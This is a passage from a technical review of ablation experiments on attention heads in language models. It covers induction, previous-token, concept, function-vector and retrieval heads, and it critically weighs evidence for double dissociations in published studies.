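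The pattern-preserving ablation of Olsson and colleagues does this, though they used it for a different purpose. They ran the model once and saved every attention pattern, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every pattern fixed to its saved values. In a model without MLP blocks, fixing the patterns makes each head's action linear. Apart from a rescaling step, the ablation then subtracts from the logits every term that passes through the head, so it cleanly measures the head's contribution to the output.

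They ran more than 50,000 head ablations on their small models, and their published table includes only this kind of ablation. The table can't show whether induction needs previous-token heads, because this kind of ablation misses what those heads contribute. The scores for induction heads don't have this problem, because induction heads raise the correct token's logit directly.

Olsson and colleagues were more cautious about models with MLP blocks. Zeroing an output may disturb later components, and an MLP block that uses two heads may still work reasonably well with only one.

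The method is much more useful when paired with an ablation that does the reverse. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, ran both on a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP blocks. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by an arbitrary label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label, and after training it was right 99.99% of the time.

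By looking at attention patterns, they identified three previous-token heads in the first layer. They ablated either these three or the layer's other five. Each time, they restored one thing in the second layer to its value from an intact run, either the attention patterns or the value vectors (what the heads copy). With the values restored, all the damage must come through the patterns, and with the patterns restored it must come through the values. The first layer's direct effect on the output was negligible, at 0.01 percentage points. Subtracting their accuracies from the intact score gives the damage in percentage points:

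| First-layer heads ablated | Damage through patterns | Damage through values |
|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads | 30.1 | 0.1 |
| Other five heads | 0.7 | 65.7 |

The architecture guarantees none of the four cells in this crossed pattern. The two sets of heads differ in size, but that can't explain the crossing, because ablating more heads would do more damage in both columns. Singh and colleagues also chose the heads by where they attend, before seeing the effects of ablating them. The result is good evidence that previous-token heads determine where the later heads attend, while the other heads shape what those later heads copy. However, the two columns are routes into a single task, so the result doesn't show that either set serves this task in particular.

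With the patterns restored, ablating the five first-layer heads that are not previous-token heads left 34% accuracy, but ablating all eight first-layer heads left 55%. Ablating the previous-token heads as well therefore raised accuracy by about 21 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that these heads can interfere with the values that later heads read. The 0.1 in the table applies only when the other five heads are working.

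### Which earlier heads feed which later ones

A model can have more than one previous-token head. When Singh and colleagues ablated the three in their model one at a time, only ablating Head 2 had a strong effect, because the other heads could compensate for a missing one. They then left only one head active in each layer and restored the values. A model that guesses between the two labels in the prompt scores 50%, so any pair of heads that scores well above that is a working path.

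They list six such paths. Head 1 feeds induction head 3, Head 2 feeds induction heads 1, 2 and 3, and Head 5 feeds induction heads 1 and 3. The strongest, from Head 2 to induction head 3, reached 90% by itself. Because the wiring is many-to-many, an induction head in the two-stage test may keep its attention pattern after the loss of one previous-token head even if the two are connected. Ablating all the previous-token heads together, or all but one, is a fairer test.

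Researchers can also estimate the wiring from the weights without running the model. The composition score for a connection through the key is

score = ‖W_O W_K‖ / (‖W_O‖ ‖W_K‖)

where W_O belongs to the earlier head, W_K belongs to the later one, and ‖·‖ measures the overall size of a matrix. A high score means that the later head's keys read from the directions the earlier head writes to. Singh and colleagues found that it recovered the most prominent connections, such as Head 2's, but was otherwise much noisier than ablation. This is not surprising, since the score measures what a head could read and not what it uses on the task.

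### Supplying a stage during training

Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which gives the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient for the first layer passes back through the second. Disabling an induction head during training can therefore change which heads develop in the layer below, although disabling it in a single forward pass cannot affect that layer.

Singh and colleagues use a toy model to explain how stages interact in training. In its simplest form, each of three stages has a strength (a, b and c), and the task is to make their product equal one:

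L = ½ (1 − abc)²

dL/da = −(1 − abc) bc

In this toy model, the gradient on a contains the product bc. Ablating the later stage from the start of training holds b at zero, so the gradient on a is also zero and the first stage never forms. A language model might develop previous-token heads anyway, because other behaviours depend on them. Training with the induction heads disabled throughout would test this. If previous-token heads still appeared, they must be useful for something other than induction.

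The formula also explains why induction tends to emerge suddenly. When all three strengths start near zero, each gradient is tiny because it contains two small factors, so the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops quickly. If a researcher supplies two finished stages, the third improves smoothly from the start because those two factors are no longer small. Singh and colleagues call this clamping. They force some of the model's activations to ideal values throughout training and observe how the rest of the model learns.

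They clamped parts of a network with one active induction head. Forcing a first-layer head to attend to the previous token made little difference, and the loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly. When they also supplied the copied token, the drop took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. Fixing the induction head's attention on the correct label removed the plateau. Supplying only the final copying step left a short plateau and a quick drop. They concluded that three parts have to develop together: the first layer's work, the matching of query to key, and the copying of the label to the output.

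Olsson and colleagues altered the keys in their models, which let one-layer models use earlier context and made two-layer models develop that ability sooner. Both experiments suggest that part of the delay is the time the first stage takes to form.

Clamping also produced a crossed pattern inside a single head. Singh and colleagues varied the training data and observed how fast each part learned when they supplied the others. Increasing the number of character types slowed the matching but not the copying, while increasing the number of possible labels slowed the copying but not the matching. The evidence comes from the shape of loss curves rather than a table of effects, and the experiment changed the data rather than lesioning the head. Even so, it separates two functions that ablating the whole head would always remove together.

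A further experiment showed that having a previous-token head is not enough. A new second layer was trained on top of the first layer of a trained network. Learning was much faster when both layers started from the same random initialization than when the first layer came from a network with a different one. A later head has to learn to read from the particular directions in which the earlier head writes, and those directions differ between networks that do the same job.

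### Previous-token ablation in larger models

All of the evidence above comes from very small models. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tried part of the two-stage test on the public language models Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has seven billion parameters but uses about one billion for any given token. Xu selected every head whose strongest pattern was attention to the previous token, at a level at least 100 times that of uniform attention, and set all their outputs to zero at once.

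Xu measured accuracy on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contained a random pair, A B, somewhere in filler text and ended with a second A, so the correct next token was B. As a control, Xu ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Model | Heads ablated | Intact | Previous-token heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
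| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Xu reads this as confirmation that previous-token heads build the keys that induction heads use. The effect is in the predicted direction in all three models, but the baselines are very low. OLMo got 20 of the 2,000 sequences right before any ablation, so the whole effect consists of 20 answers. Ablating random heads raised the number of correct answers to 44, which is a larger change than the effect itself.

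In OLMoE, ablating random heads removed 3.5 of the 4.8 points, compared with 4.5 for the previous-token heads. Most of the loss therefore occurs even when the ablated heads are chosen at random. Xu attributes a control drop of the same size in a parallel experiment on induction heads to the many other heads involved in induction in the sampled layers. That may be correct, but it would mean the control is not neutral.

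In the parallel experiment, Xu ablated three or four induction heads per model, which left accuracy at 0.25% in Pythia, 0.05% in OLMo and zero in OLMoE. The control figures are 4.40%, 2.20% and 1.30%, the same as in the table above. Xu ablated different numbers of heads in different layers in the two experiments, so controls matched to each would be very unlikely to agree to the second decimal in all three models. At least one set of controls is probably reported with the wrong experiment.

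Controls of this kind also vary widely. For a larger set of heads in Pythia, Xu's original random ablation gave an accuracy of 36.05%, nine times the intact score, while eight further draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu could not find out why the original result was so high. Xu recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and the single figure for OLMoE does not meet that standard.

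The ablation may also have removed more than one stage. Xu notes that the previous-token and induction sets have no heads in common in Pythia but partly overlap in the other two models, so ablating the previous-token heads in those models also removed some induction heads. In OLMo, the strongest previous-token head is in layer 11, so it cannot feed the two heads that carry nearly all the induction, which are in layers 2 and 4. Weaker previous-token heads in layers 0 and 1 could, but ablating all nine previous-token heads at once doesn't show which ones mattered.

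The evidence is strongest in Pythia, where correct answers fell from 81 to zero and the sets do not overlap. But Xu reports accuracy and not what the induction heads attended to after the ablation, so the most informative cell of the two-stage table is empty. Accuracy would also collapse if the previous-token heads supported some other step that copying needs.

An earlier experiment in the same paper, on a model with 124 million parameters, had a higher baseline of 16.1%. Ablating any one of three induction heads lowered this by 5 to 10 points, while ablating any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most one point. Many-to-many wiring would explain why ablating a single previous-token head has so little effect, but so would those three heads having no role in induction.

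### Two first stages side by side

The stages of an ordinary induction circuit form a chain, so ablating them can't produce a double dissociation on copying. Some language models have two first stages in parallel. A masked diffusion model fills in hidden tokens over several rounds and can attend to text on both sides of a gap. Because the token at the gap is hidden, the model has to match the neighbours rather than look for an earlier copy of the token.

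Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small models of this kind without MLP blocks in *Induction in Both Directions*. They found one dominant previous-token head and one dominant next-token head in each model's first layer. Later induction heads use the outputs of these two heads to find a position with the same neighbouring token, then copy the token at that position.

On ordinary repeated text, the two heads do not dissociate. Catruna and Radoi measured how much the repetition raised the log-probability of the hidden token. In the three two-layer models, the increase was about 3.5 to 3.9. Ablating the previous-token head lowered it by 2.1 to 2.5, and ablating the next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1. In each model, the two reductions add up to more than the whole increase, because both ablations disrupt the same copying step.

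To separate the heads, they wrote prompts in which the two neighbours point to different answers. The gap has X on its left and Y on its right. Elsewhere in the prompt, A follows X but does not precede Y, and B precedes Y but does not follow X. The intact models gave A and B similar probabilities, with log p(A) − log p(B) between −0.01 and 0.32, compared with 2.1 to 2.8 when both neighbours supported A. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A.

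This is much better evidence than finding that an earlier head is unaffected. Both heads are in the same layer, so the architecture doesn't determine which way the prediction moves. There is also no obvious reason why general disruption would favour either answer, let alone a different one for each head.

It still does not demonstrate a double dissociation, because Catruna and Radoi give the direction of the shifts but not their size, and the readout is a difference between two answers, A and B. Suppose removing the previous-token head lowered log p(A) by 2 and log p(B) by 1, while removing the next-token head lowered them by 2.5 and 4. The predictions would shift in opposite directions, as reported, but the second ablation would do more damage to both answers. Reporting the two log-probabilities separately would show whether this happened.

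The weights make that alternative less likely. Catruna and Radoi split each induction head's attention score into the contributions of earlier components. For each induction head, the largest contribution came from a single first-layer head that supplied both the query at the gap and the key at the matching place. This contribution added 2.7 to 8.3 points to the score, and no other reached 2.4. Some induction heads relied on the previous-token head and others on the next-token head, as two separate pathways would require.

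## Crossed ablation of two sets of heads

A double dissociation needs two sets of heads and two tasks with separate scores. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, using an idea from research on reading. Readers can turn letters into sounds or go straight from a written word to its meaning. One patient with a brain injury that had damaged the first route read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

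Feucht and colleagues proposed that language models copy text by two routes. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, which works on any text. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, which also helps the model translate it.

### Choosing token heads and concept heads

They ranked the heads by causal effect before ablating any of them. Take the word "waxwing", which a model might receive as the three tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again, so the model should continue with "waxwing". In a corrupted version of the prompt, the first half contains other tokens, so the model has nothing to copy. Feucht and colleagues took one head's output at the last random token of the intact prompt and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted one. They then computed two scores for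 the head:

concept score = average rise in the probability of the word's second token

token score = average rise in the probability of the next random token

The concept score is based on the probability of "ax" when the corrupted prompt already ends in "w". A head that copies one token at a time would raise the probability of "w" but should not raise that of "ax", so a rise in "ax" suggests that the head carries the whole word. For the token score, random tokens replace the word.

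A head could also get a high concept score by copying any run of tokens, whether or not they form a word. To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured how much each head raised the second of two random tokens. In all four models, the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words.

The ranking didn't use attention patterns, but the patterns are consistent with the heads' names. Token heads tend to attend to the token they are about to copy, while concept heads tend to attend to the last token of the word, where models usually store information about the whole word.

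### Copying nonsense and translating words

In the main task, the prompt is a numbered list of ten words followed by a matching second list. The second list stops after the number 10, and the model has to supply the last word. The second list can contain English translations (from five languages), synonyms, antonyms, the same words in capitals, or exact copies. In another version, both lists contain the same random tokens. Feucht and colleagues used 1,024 prompts per task and scored only the first token of the answer.

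They then mean-ablated the top k heads of each ranking at every token position, for a range of values of k. The replacement values came from 1,024 documents of general text. They plotted the results as a share of each model's original accuracy. In words, the four cells for each model are as follows, where "semantic tasks" means translation, synonyms and antonyms:

| Model | Semantic tasks, concept heads ablated | Nonsense copying, concept heads ablated | Semantic tasks, token heads ablated | Nonsense copying, token heads ablated |
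|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Large drop | No effect | No effect | Fails |
| Llama-3-8b | Large drop | Little effect | Little effect | Large drop |
| OLMo-2-7b | Large drop | Some damage | Little effect | Large drop |
| Pythia-6.9b | Large drop | Much smaller drop | Clear drop | Large drop |

Llama-2-7b shows the crossed pattern. The two small values in its row are also close to zero, so the row contains two clean single dissociations as well. General disruption can't explain this, because after each ablation the model still does one of the tasks about as well as before.

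The token score measures how much a head helps to copy random tokens, so it is unsurprising that ablating the heads with the highest token scores stops the model from copying random tokens. The concept score comes from repeating English names, so heads with high concept scores did not have to matter for translation. The damage to translation from ablating them is therefore more informative, as are the two cells in which ablation spared the task.

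Llama-3-8b behaves similarly, except that capitalizing words seems to use both kinds of head. Llama-2-7b could still do the capitalization tasks after ablation of either set.

### OLMo and Pythia

In OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept heads also damages nonsense copying. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two sets of heads overlap more in this model than in the Llama models. For small values of k, more heads appear in both rankings, and those heads are ablated in both conditions.

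Overlap of this kind hides sparing, but it need not hide a crossed pattern. Let S be the heads that appear in both sets, and A and B the heads that appear in only one. If the effects of ablating them add up, the shared damage cancels:

D(A ∪ S, X) − D(B ∪ S, X) = D(A, X) − D(B, X)

The comparison within a task therefore gives the same result as it would without the shared heads. This cancellation fails when ablating S alone reduces the score to zero, because ablating A or B then can't lower it further. In OLMo-2-7b, the two ablations still have visibly different effects, so ablating S alone does not reduce the score to zero, and the table still shows the crossed pattern.

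Unlike in the other models, ablating the token heads in Pythia-6.9b damages translation, synonyms and antonyms as well as nonsense copying. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. They note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, and suggest that its two kinds of induction may still be partly fused.

They infer that some separation remains in Pythia because ablating concept heads damages the semantic tasks much more than the surface tasks. But this compares two tasks under one ablation. If ablating the token heads damages translation at least as much as ablating the concept heads, the results don't cross, and a single shared resource could explain them. Pythia could still copy English words and put them into capitals fairly well without its token heads, though, so the damage is not completely general.

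Training length is a plausible explanation, but the four models also differ in their data and design. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b both have public checkpoints (copies saved during training), so researchers could test the explanation by repeating the ablation on early checkpoints of OLMo. If OLMo's results at 0.3 trillion tokens looked like Pythia's, and the effects of the two ablations separated later, that would strongly support the explanation. The copying scores offer some indirect evidence, since some of OLMo's top concept heads had high token scores earlier in training, although this pattern is less clear in Pythia.

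### Word length and the number of routes

Feucht and colleagues scored concept heads on multi-token words, so their experiment might only have separated long words from short ones. To test this, they repeated it on Llama-2-7b with words of a fixed number of tokens. The separation remained for single-token words but was weaker than for words of two and three tokens, because ablating concept heads did less damage to the translation of single-token French words. Word length therefore explains part of the effect, and token heads may help translate single-token words.

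English copying survived each ablation on its own. Feucht and colleagues attribute this to the two routes, since a model can copy an English word either token by token or by its meaning. English copying could also have survived because it is an easy task. Ablating both sets together would distinguish the two explanations. If either route is enough, English copying should fail under the joint ablation, while a task that needs neither route should survive.

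The models' free generations suggest that the surviving ability is limited. Feucht and colleagues gave each model an English word list twice, ablated the top 32 token heads, and let it write the list a third time. Llama-3-8b copied the words but left out the numbers. Llama-2-7b wrote sentences that used some of the words, while OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of them. In the scored task, the prompt already contains nine words of the second list and only one token counts, so a model can score well without being able to start or sustain a copy.

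### Paraphrase in place of copying

The same ablation made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied. Llama-2-7b normally repeated a long literary sentence word for word. With 32 token heads ablated, it wrote a sentence with nearly the same meaning, changing a preposition, dropping one phrase and moving another. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as a one-line command that does the same thing. The other three models' versions of the code were not equivalent.

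Pythia again differed. With 32 heads ablated, its paraphrase began like the original but continued with different content. With 16 heads ablated and a longer opening provided, Pythia copied nearly all of the original.

These errors provide evidence that accuracy can't. A generally disrupted model would be expected to make all sorts of mistakes, including ones that change the meaning. The two-route theory predicts mistakes that preserve the meaning, which resemble reading "canary" as "parrot". However, the evidence consists of a few texts per model, and Feucht and colleagues chose 32 heads because this was enough to show the effect without stopping the copying altogether. Counting how often errors preserve the meaning, and comparing that with the same count after ablating 32 other heads, would give stronger evidence.

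### When two sets of heads give the same row

Feucht and colleagues also ablated function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. This greatly reduced performance on the list tasks that token copying can't solve, much as ablating concept heads did. From these results alone, the two sets would seem to have the same role. In both Llama models, the top concept head is also the top function-vector head by a large margin.

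Yet the two sets appear to do different jobs. When Feucht and colleagues moved the heads' outputs from one translation prompt to another, concept heads changed which word the model produced, and function-vector heads could change the word's language. Translation requires both the right word and the right language, so losing either set of heads ruins it. An ablation study could separate the two sets only with a task that requires one but not the other.

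### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They wanted to know which kind a model uses to learn a task from a few examples.

Yin and Steinhardt gave each head an induction score, which is how much it attends to the token after the earlier copy of the current one in repeated random sequences. They also gave each head a function-vector score, which measures its causal effect. For this score, they averaged the head's output over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as producing the opposite of a word. They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers, which don't demonstrate the task, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. The two sets were the top 2% of heads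 by each score.

In seven of the 12 models the two sets had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But in most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads were in the same range for function-vector score. A simple ablation of the top induction heads would therefore also remove some heads that act a little like function-vector heads.

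To deal with this overlap, Yin and Steinhardt skipped any head in the top 2% by function-vector score when they ablated the top induction heads, and took the next-ranked induction head instead. They likewise skipped any head in the top 2% by induction score when they ablated the top function-vector heads. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads and compared the results with ablations of randomly chosen heads.

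The purge is only partial in the larger ablations. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% contains about 20 heads, but a 20% ablation removes about 205, so the two ablated sets can still share heads from further down the rankings.

They used two measures. The first was accuracy on 19 tasks, each with ten examples in the prompt, and none of these tasks had contributed to the function-vector scores. The second was the measure of in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference between the loss at the 50th token and at the 500th, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference. They averaged it over 10,000 stretches of ordinary text. After the purge, the results depended on the size of the model:

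| Parameters | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | Both sets matter about equally | Neither set matters more than random heads |
| Above 345 million | Function-vector heads matter more | Induction heads matter more |
| Above 1 billion | Function-vector heads matter more, induction heads about as much as random heads | Induction heads matter more, by a shrinking margin |

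The smallest model shows no dissociation. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating each set of heads does more damage than ablating the other on a different measure. As models grow, the gap between the two sets becomes large on few-shot accuracy and small on token-loss difference.

Ablating induction heads damaged few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did. In models above 1 billion parameters, this extra damage disappeared when the ablation excluded the top function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that most of the earlier effect came from heads that do both jobs, and that researchers may have credited induction with an effect that came from function vectors. Ablating function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy when the top induction heads were excluded, which supports their reading.

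However, the ranking methods may bias the comparison towards function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on answers in few-shot prompts, then tested them on other few-shot prompts. They chose induction heads for where they attend on random tokens. A head can attend to the right place but write little, so the induction set may include heads that barely affect any output. Feucht and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking both of their sets by effect. Doing the same here would show how much of the gap in few-shot accuracy comes from the choice of score.

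### Why the token-loss difference is a weak second task

The crossed pattern also depends on a measure that can stay level, or even improve, when the model gets worse. As Olsson and colleagues noted, it can rise when an ablation damages ordinary prediction. These invented losses show what this could do to a crossed ablation:

| | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
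| Intact | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Function-vector heads ablated | 3.40 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| Induction heads ablated | 3.05 | 2.80 | 0.25 |

Ablating the induction heads worsens the token-loss difference, while ablating the function-vector heads does not. However, the loss at both positions is higher after ablating the function-vector heads than after ablating the induction heads. If ablating the function-vector heads also reduced few-shot accuracy more, it would be the more damaging ablation on both loss and accuracy, and the crossed pattern would appear only because the token-loss difference subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at the other.

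The proof that a single resource can't produce a crossed pattern assumes that neither score falls as the resource increases, but a difference between two losses doesn't meet this condition. Publishing the loss at each position would show whether this problem affects the results. Yin and Steinhardt conclude only that the second measure and few-shot accuracy capture very different things.

The list tasks of Feucht and colleagues offer a better second measure, because both tasks are scored by accuracy. Ablating token induction heads stopped the model from copying nonsense lists but left translation intact in Llama-2-7b. Ablating function-vector heads damaged translation and the other tasks that the model can't solve by copying tokens. Together these results suggest a crossed pattern between the two sets of heads that doesn't depend on the token-loss difference.

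### Heads that change role during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the final function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later declined. They found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

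They consider two explanations: induction may be an early stage that some heads leave behind, or function-vector heads may do induction and something else at once, so that their induction scores fall as their attention spreads out. The purged ablation favours the first explanation, because function-vector heads with low induction scores still matter. If that explanation is right, a crossed ablation describes only the checkpoint it was run on, and a head could belong to the other set at an earlier checkpoint.

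### Function-vector heads that work against the task

Both studies ablate function-vector heads as one set and treat the damage as a measure of the set's contribution. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that such a set can contain heads with opposing effects.

Wang used three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains four pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as "A if the digits add up to more than 7", and a fifth pair for the model to label. One family of rules compares digits or sums with a threshold or with each other, and another tests whether the sum is divisible by a certain number. The readout is the logit difference between the correct and wrong labels, in nats (natural-logarithm units).

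Wang first looked for heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples, which gave 20 to 30 candidates per model and task. Pairs of prompts with the same question but different rules then showed whether each head moved the answer towards the correct label or away from it. Wang calls the supporting heads writers and the opposing ones cancellers. With these roles fixed, Wang zero-ablated each group on 500 new prompts. Negative numbers mean that the model favoured the correct label less:

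| Rules and model | Writers ablated (nats) | Cancellers ablated (nats) | Both ablated (nats) | Accuracy, cancellers ablated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | +6.8 |
| Threshold, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | +2.4 |
| Threshold, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | +4.6 |
| Division, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | +3.4 |
| Division, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | +3.6 |
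| Division, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | +3.6 |

In the first row, the effects of the two groups cancel almost exactly. Someone who ablated all 14 heads together and looked only at this readout would conclude that they don't matter for the task, although removing either group alone changes the result. A spared cell in a crossed ablation could hide the same kind of cancellation. Ablating the heads one at a time, or in groups sorted by the sign of their effect, would reveal it.

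The models were poor at these tasks, so the accuracy figures are less reliable. The 410-million-parameter model got 54.6% of the threshold questions right, against 50% for guessing, and many of its answers were close enough for a small shift to flip them. On the division rules, ablating both groups in the same model lowered the average readout by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 points. Mean ablation of the cancellers changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +7.4 points, so accuracy does not always improve under another kind of ablation. The direction of the shift in nats is more reliable, since it was the same in all six settings under both methods.

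Both groups act on one task, so this is not a double dissociation. Wang also tested the smallest model's groups on other tasks to see whether their roles carried over. One group of cancellers supported the correct answer when the model had to give antonyms, but still opposed it when the model had to name capital cities. "Canceller" therefore describes what a head does on a particular task. The antonym and rule tasks would form a crossed pattern if ablating those cancellers also hurt antonym performance more than ablating the writers did.

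It's unclear how much this affects Yin and Steinhardt's experiment. They ranked heads by how much each one raised the correct answer, averaged over many tasks, which favours writer heads. Wang's candidates came from a different screen, which deliberately kept heads that contributed in either direction. But a head with a high average in Yin and Steinhardt's ranking can still oppose the correct answer on some tasks, and the set would then look less important on those tasks than its members are.

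### Finding information in the prompt and recalling it

Another crossed ablation separates looking something up in the prompt from recalling it. In *Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the tasks come from 570 reasoning questions that GPT-4o split into 3,402 smaller ones, each labeled with one of eight mental functions. "What is the normal cost of the subscription?" counts as retrieval if the prompt gives the price, while "Which part of the body do people use to speak?" counts as knowledge recall.

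Ma and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the function, retrieval or recall, from the heads' outputs. They ranked the heads by their contribution to the classifier's decision and kept those above the point where the contributions levelled off. This gave 118 retrieval heads and 105 recall heads in Llama3.1-8B, and 115 and 119 in Qwen3-8B, with each set making up about a tenth of the model's heads. To switch off a head, they multiplied its values by a very small number, such as 0.001, which is nearly the same as zero ablation. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

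Both readouts compare the model's answer after ablation with its answer before. COMET, a score from machine translation, rates how similar two texts are. What Ma and colleagues call accuracy is the percentage of answers that stayed about the same, so it measures change and not correctness. Lower numbers mean more damage:

| Model | Heads ablated | Retrieval, same answer | Recall, same answer | Retrieval, COMET | Recall, COMET |
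|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | Random | 84.71 | 83.84 | 90.83 | 87.85 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Retrieval | 8.24 | 33.33 | 44.96 | 72.05 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Recall | 75.29 | 38.38 | 86.79 | 56.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.29 | 53.54 | 92.81 | 89.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.24 | 57.58 | 59.19 | 79.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.18 | 30.30 | 83.31 | 64.81 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that ablating the heads for a function damages that function much more than ablating the other set does. In Qwen this is true on both measures, but in Llama it is true only on COMET. On the other measure, the percentage of answers that stayed the same, ablating Llama's retrieval heads did more damage to retrieval than ablating its recall heads did (8.24% against 75.29%), and also slightly more damage to recall (33.33% against 38.38%).

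Llama's results on that measure are two single dissociations of unequal size. Ablating each set of heads damaged its own function more than the other function, but a single resource shared by both functions could produce these results.

The reversal is small, though. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 99 recall questions, in which case the reversal comes from a difference of five answers (38 against 33). That is too small to show that Llama's retrieval heads matter more for recall than its recall heads do. I would treat Llama's results as a tie on one measure and a clear difference on the other, so the crossed pattern is suggestive in Llama and much stronger in Qwen.

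Even Qwen's retrieval heads may contribute to recall. Ablating them left 57.58% of recall answers unchanged, compared with 53.54% for random heads, but COMET fell to 79.26, compared with 89.90 for random heads. Ablating random heads changed nearly half of Qwen's recall answers, which suggests that the share of unchanged answers is sensitive to almost any disturbance.

We would expect retrieval heads to affect recall because the model has to find the question, the main problem and any earlier answers in its prompt before it can recall anything useful about them. Retrieval would then be a first stage for both tasks. The results in both models fit this explanation. On COMET, ablating the retrieval heads damaged recall more than ablating the recall heads damaged retrieval, measured against random ablation. A recall task with a very short prompt and no distracting text would need less retrieval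 and might separate the two sets of heads better.

When Ma and colleagues ablated retrieval heads throughout the chain of questions in Llama, accuracy on the later calculation, inference, logic and decision steps also fell to zero. This doesn't show that those steps use retrieval heads directly, because each step received the earlier answers. A wrong price from the retrieval step would make the calculation wrong even if every head involved in arithmetic still worked.

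The crossed test covered only one of the 28 possible pairs of the eight functions. Some of the other pairs would probably be harder to separate, because Ma and colleagues found that heads for reasoning, inference and decision-making cluster together.

### Fitting a mask to produce the dissociation

The experiments so far started with chosen heads and tested whether ablating them produced a crossed pattern. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead searched for heads whose removal would separate the ability to follow written instructions from the ability to work out a task from examples.

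Their method multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). The weights of the model stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the gates. To separate two kinds of prompt, the search minimises

loss on the prompts to retain − loss on the prompts to forget

so it looks for gates that keep the model good at one kind and make it bad at the other. A small penalty also pushes gates towards zero when they make no difference.

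Nam and colleagues used six word tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation from English to French. One version of each prompt gave ten examples, and the other gave a written instruction and a single example. They fitted the gates on five tasks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested them on the sixth, for each task in turn and in both directions. For making singular nouns plural, the results were:

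| Gates fitted to remove | Ten examples | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact) | 98% | 98% |
| Following instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Learning from examples | 0% | 21% |

A crossed pattern on the five fitted tasks would be weak evidence, because the search was designed to produce one. The held-out task is a real test because the search didn't use it. The result on that task can't be explained by a single ability that both kinds of prompt depend on equally, or by one mask removing more than the other.

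The results for plurals show a crossover, but only one row of the table is a clean single dissociation. Gates that removed instruction following lowered the model's score with examples by only 6 points, while gates that removed learning from examples lowered its score with instructions by 77 points, most of its original score. The second inequality still holds because the remaining 21% is above zero.

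A crossed pattern is easy to obtain in this experiment. Performance on the prompts to be forgotten fell to zero or nearly zero, so any higher score on the retained prompts completes the pattern. The results for individual tasks are more informative. Nam and colleagues report that the retained ability survived in both directions for English-French translation and the past tense. For capital cities it survived only when the gates retained instructions, and for capitalisation and plurals only when they retained examples. For antonyms it survived in neither direction. They conclude that the two abilities may be separable at the level of heads, depending on the task.

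The labels "instruction following" and "learning from examples" may also be too broad. All the prompts of one kind, including those for the held-out task, share a layout. Gates that stop the model from using a layout of ten questions and answers would produce the same result as gates that stop it from learning from examples in general. Testing the same gates on examples in another format would separate these explanations. The instruction prompts also contain an example, so damage to learning from examples might lower performance on them directly.

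The gates also do not identify a fixed set of heads for either ability. In their main experiments, Nam and colleagues fitted gates ten times for each task with different random seeds. On grammar tasks, about 70% of heads scored high for helping in at least one run, but at most 1.5% did so in every run. Many different sets of heads can apparently support the same task, and whether a given head matters depends on which others are active. A crossed pattern between two fitted masks is therefore evidence that the model's abilities can be impaired separately, but weak evidence about the role of any individual head in them.

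## Testing heads against many tasks and moving their activations

A crossed ablation fills in four cells of the dissociation matrix, the table of head sets against tasks. It can show that one set matters more than another for a task, but either set may also matter for many unmeasured tasks. Screens address this by testing every head in a model and measuring the damage on many tasks.

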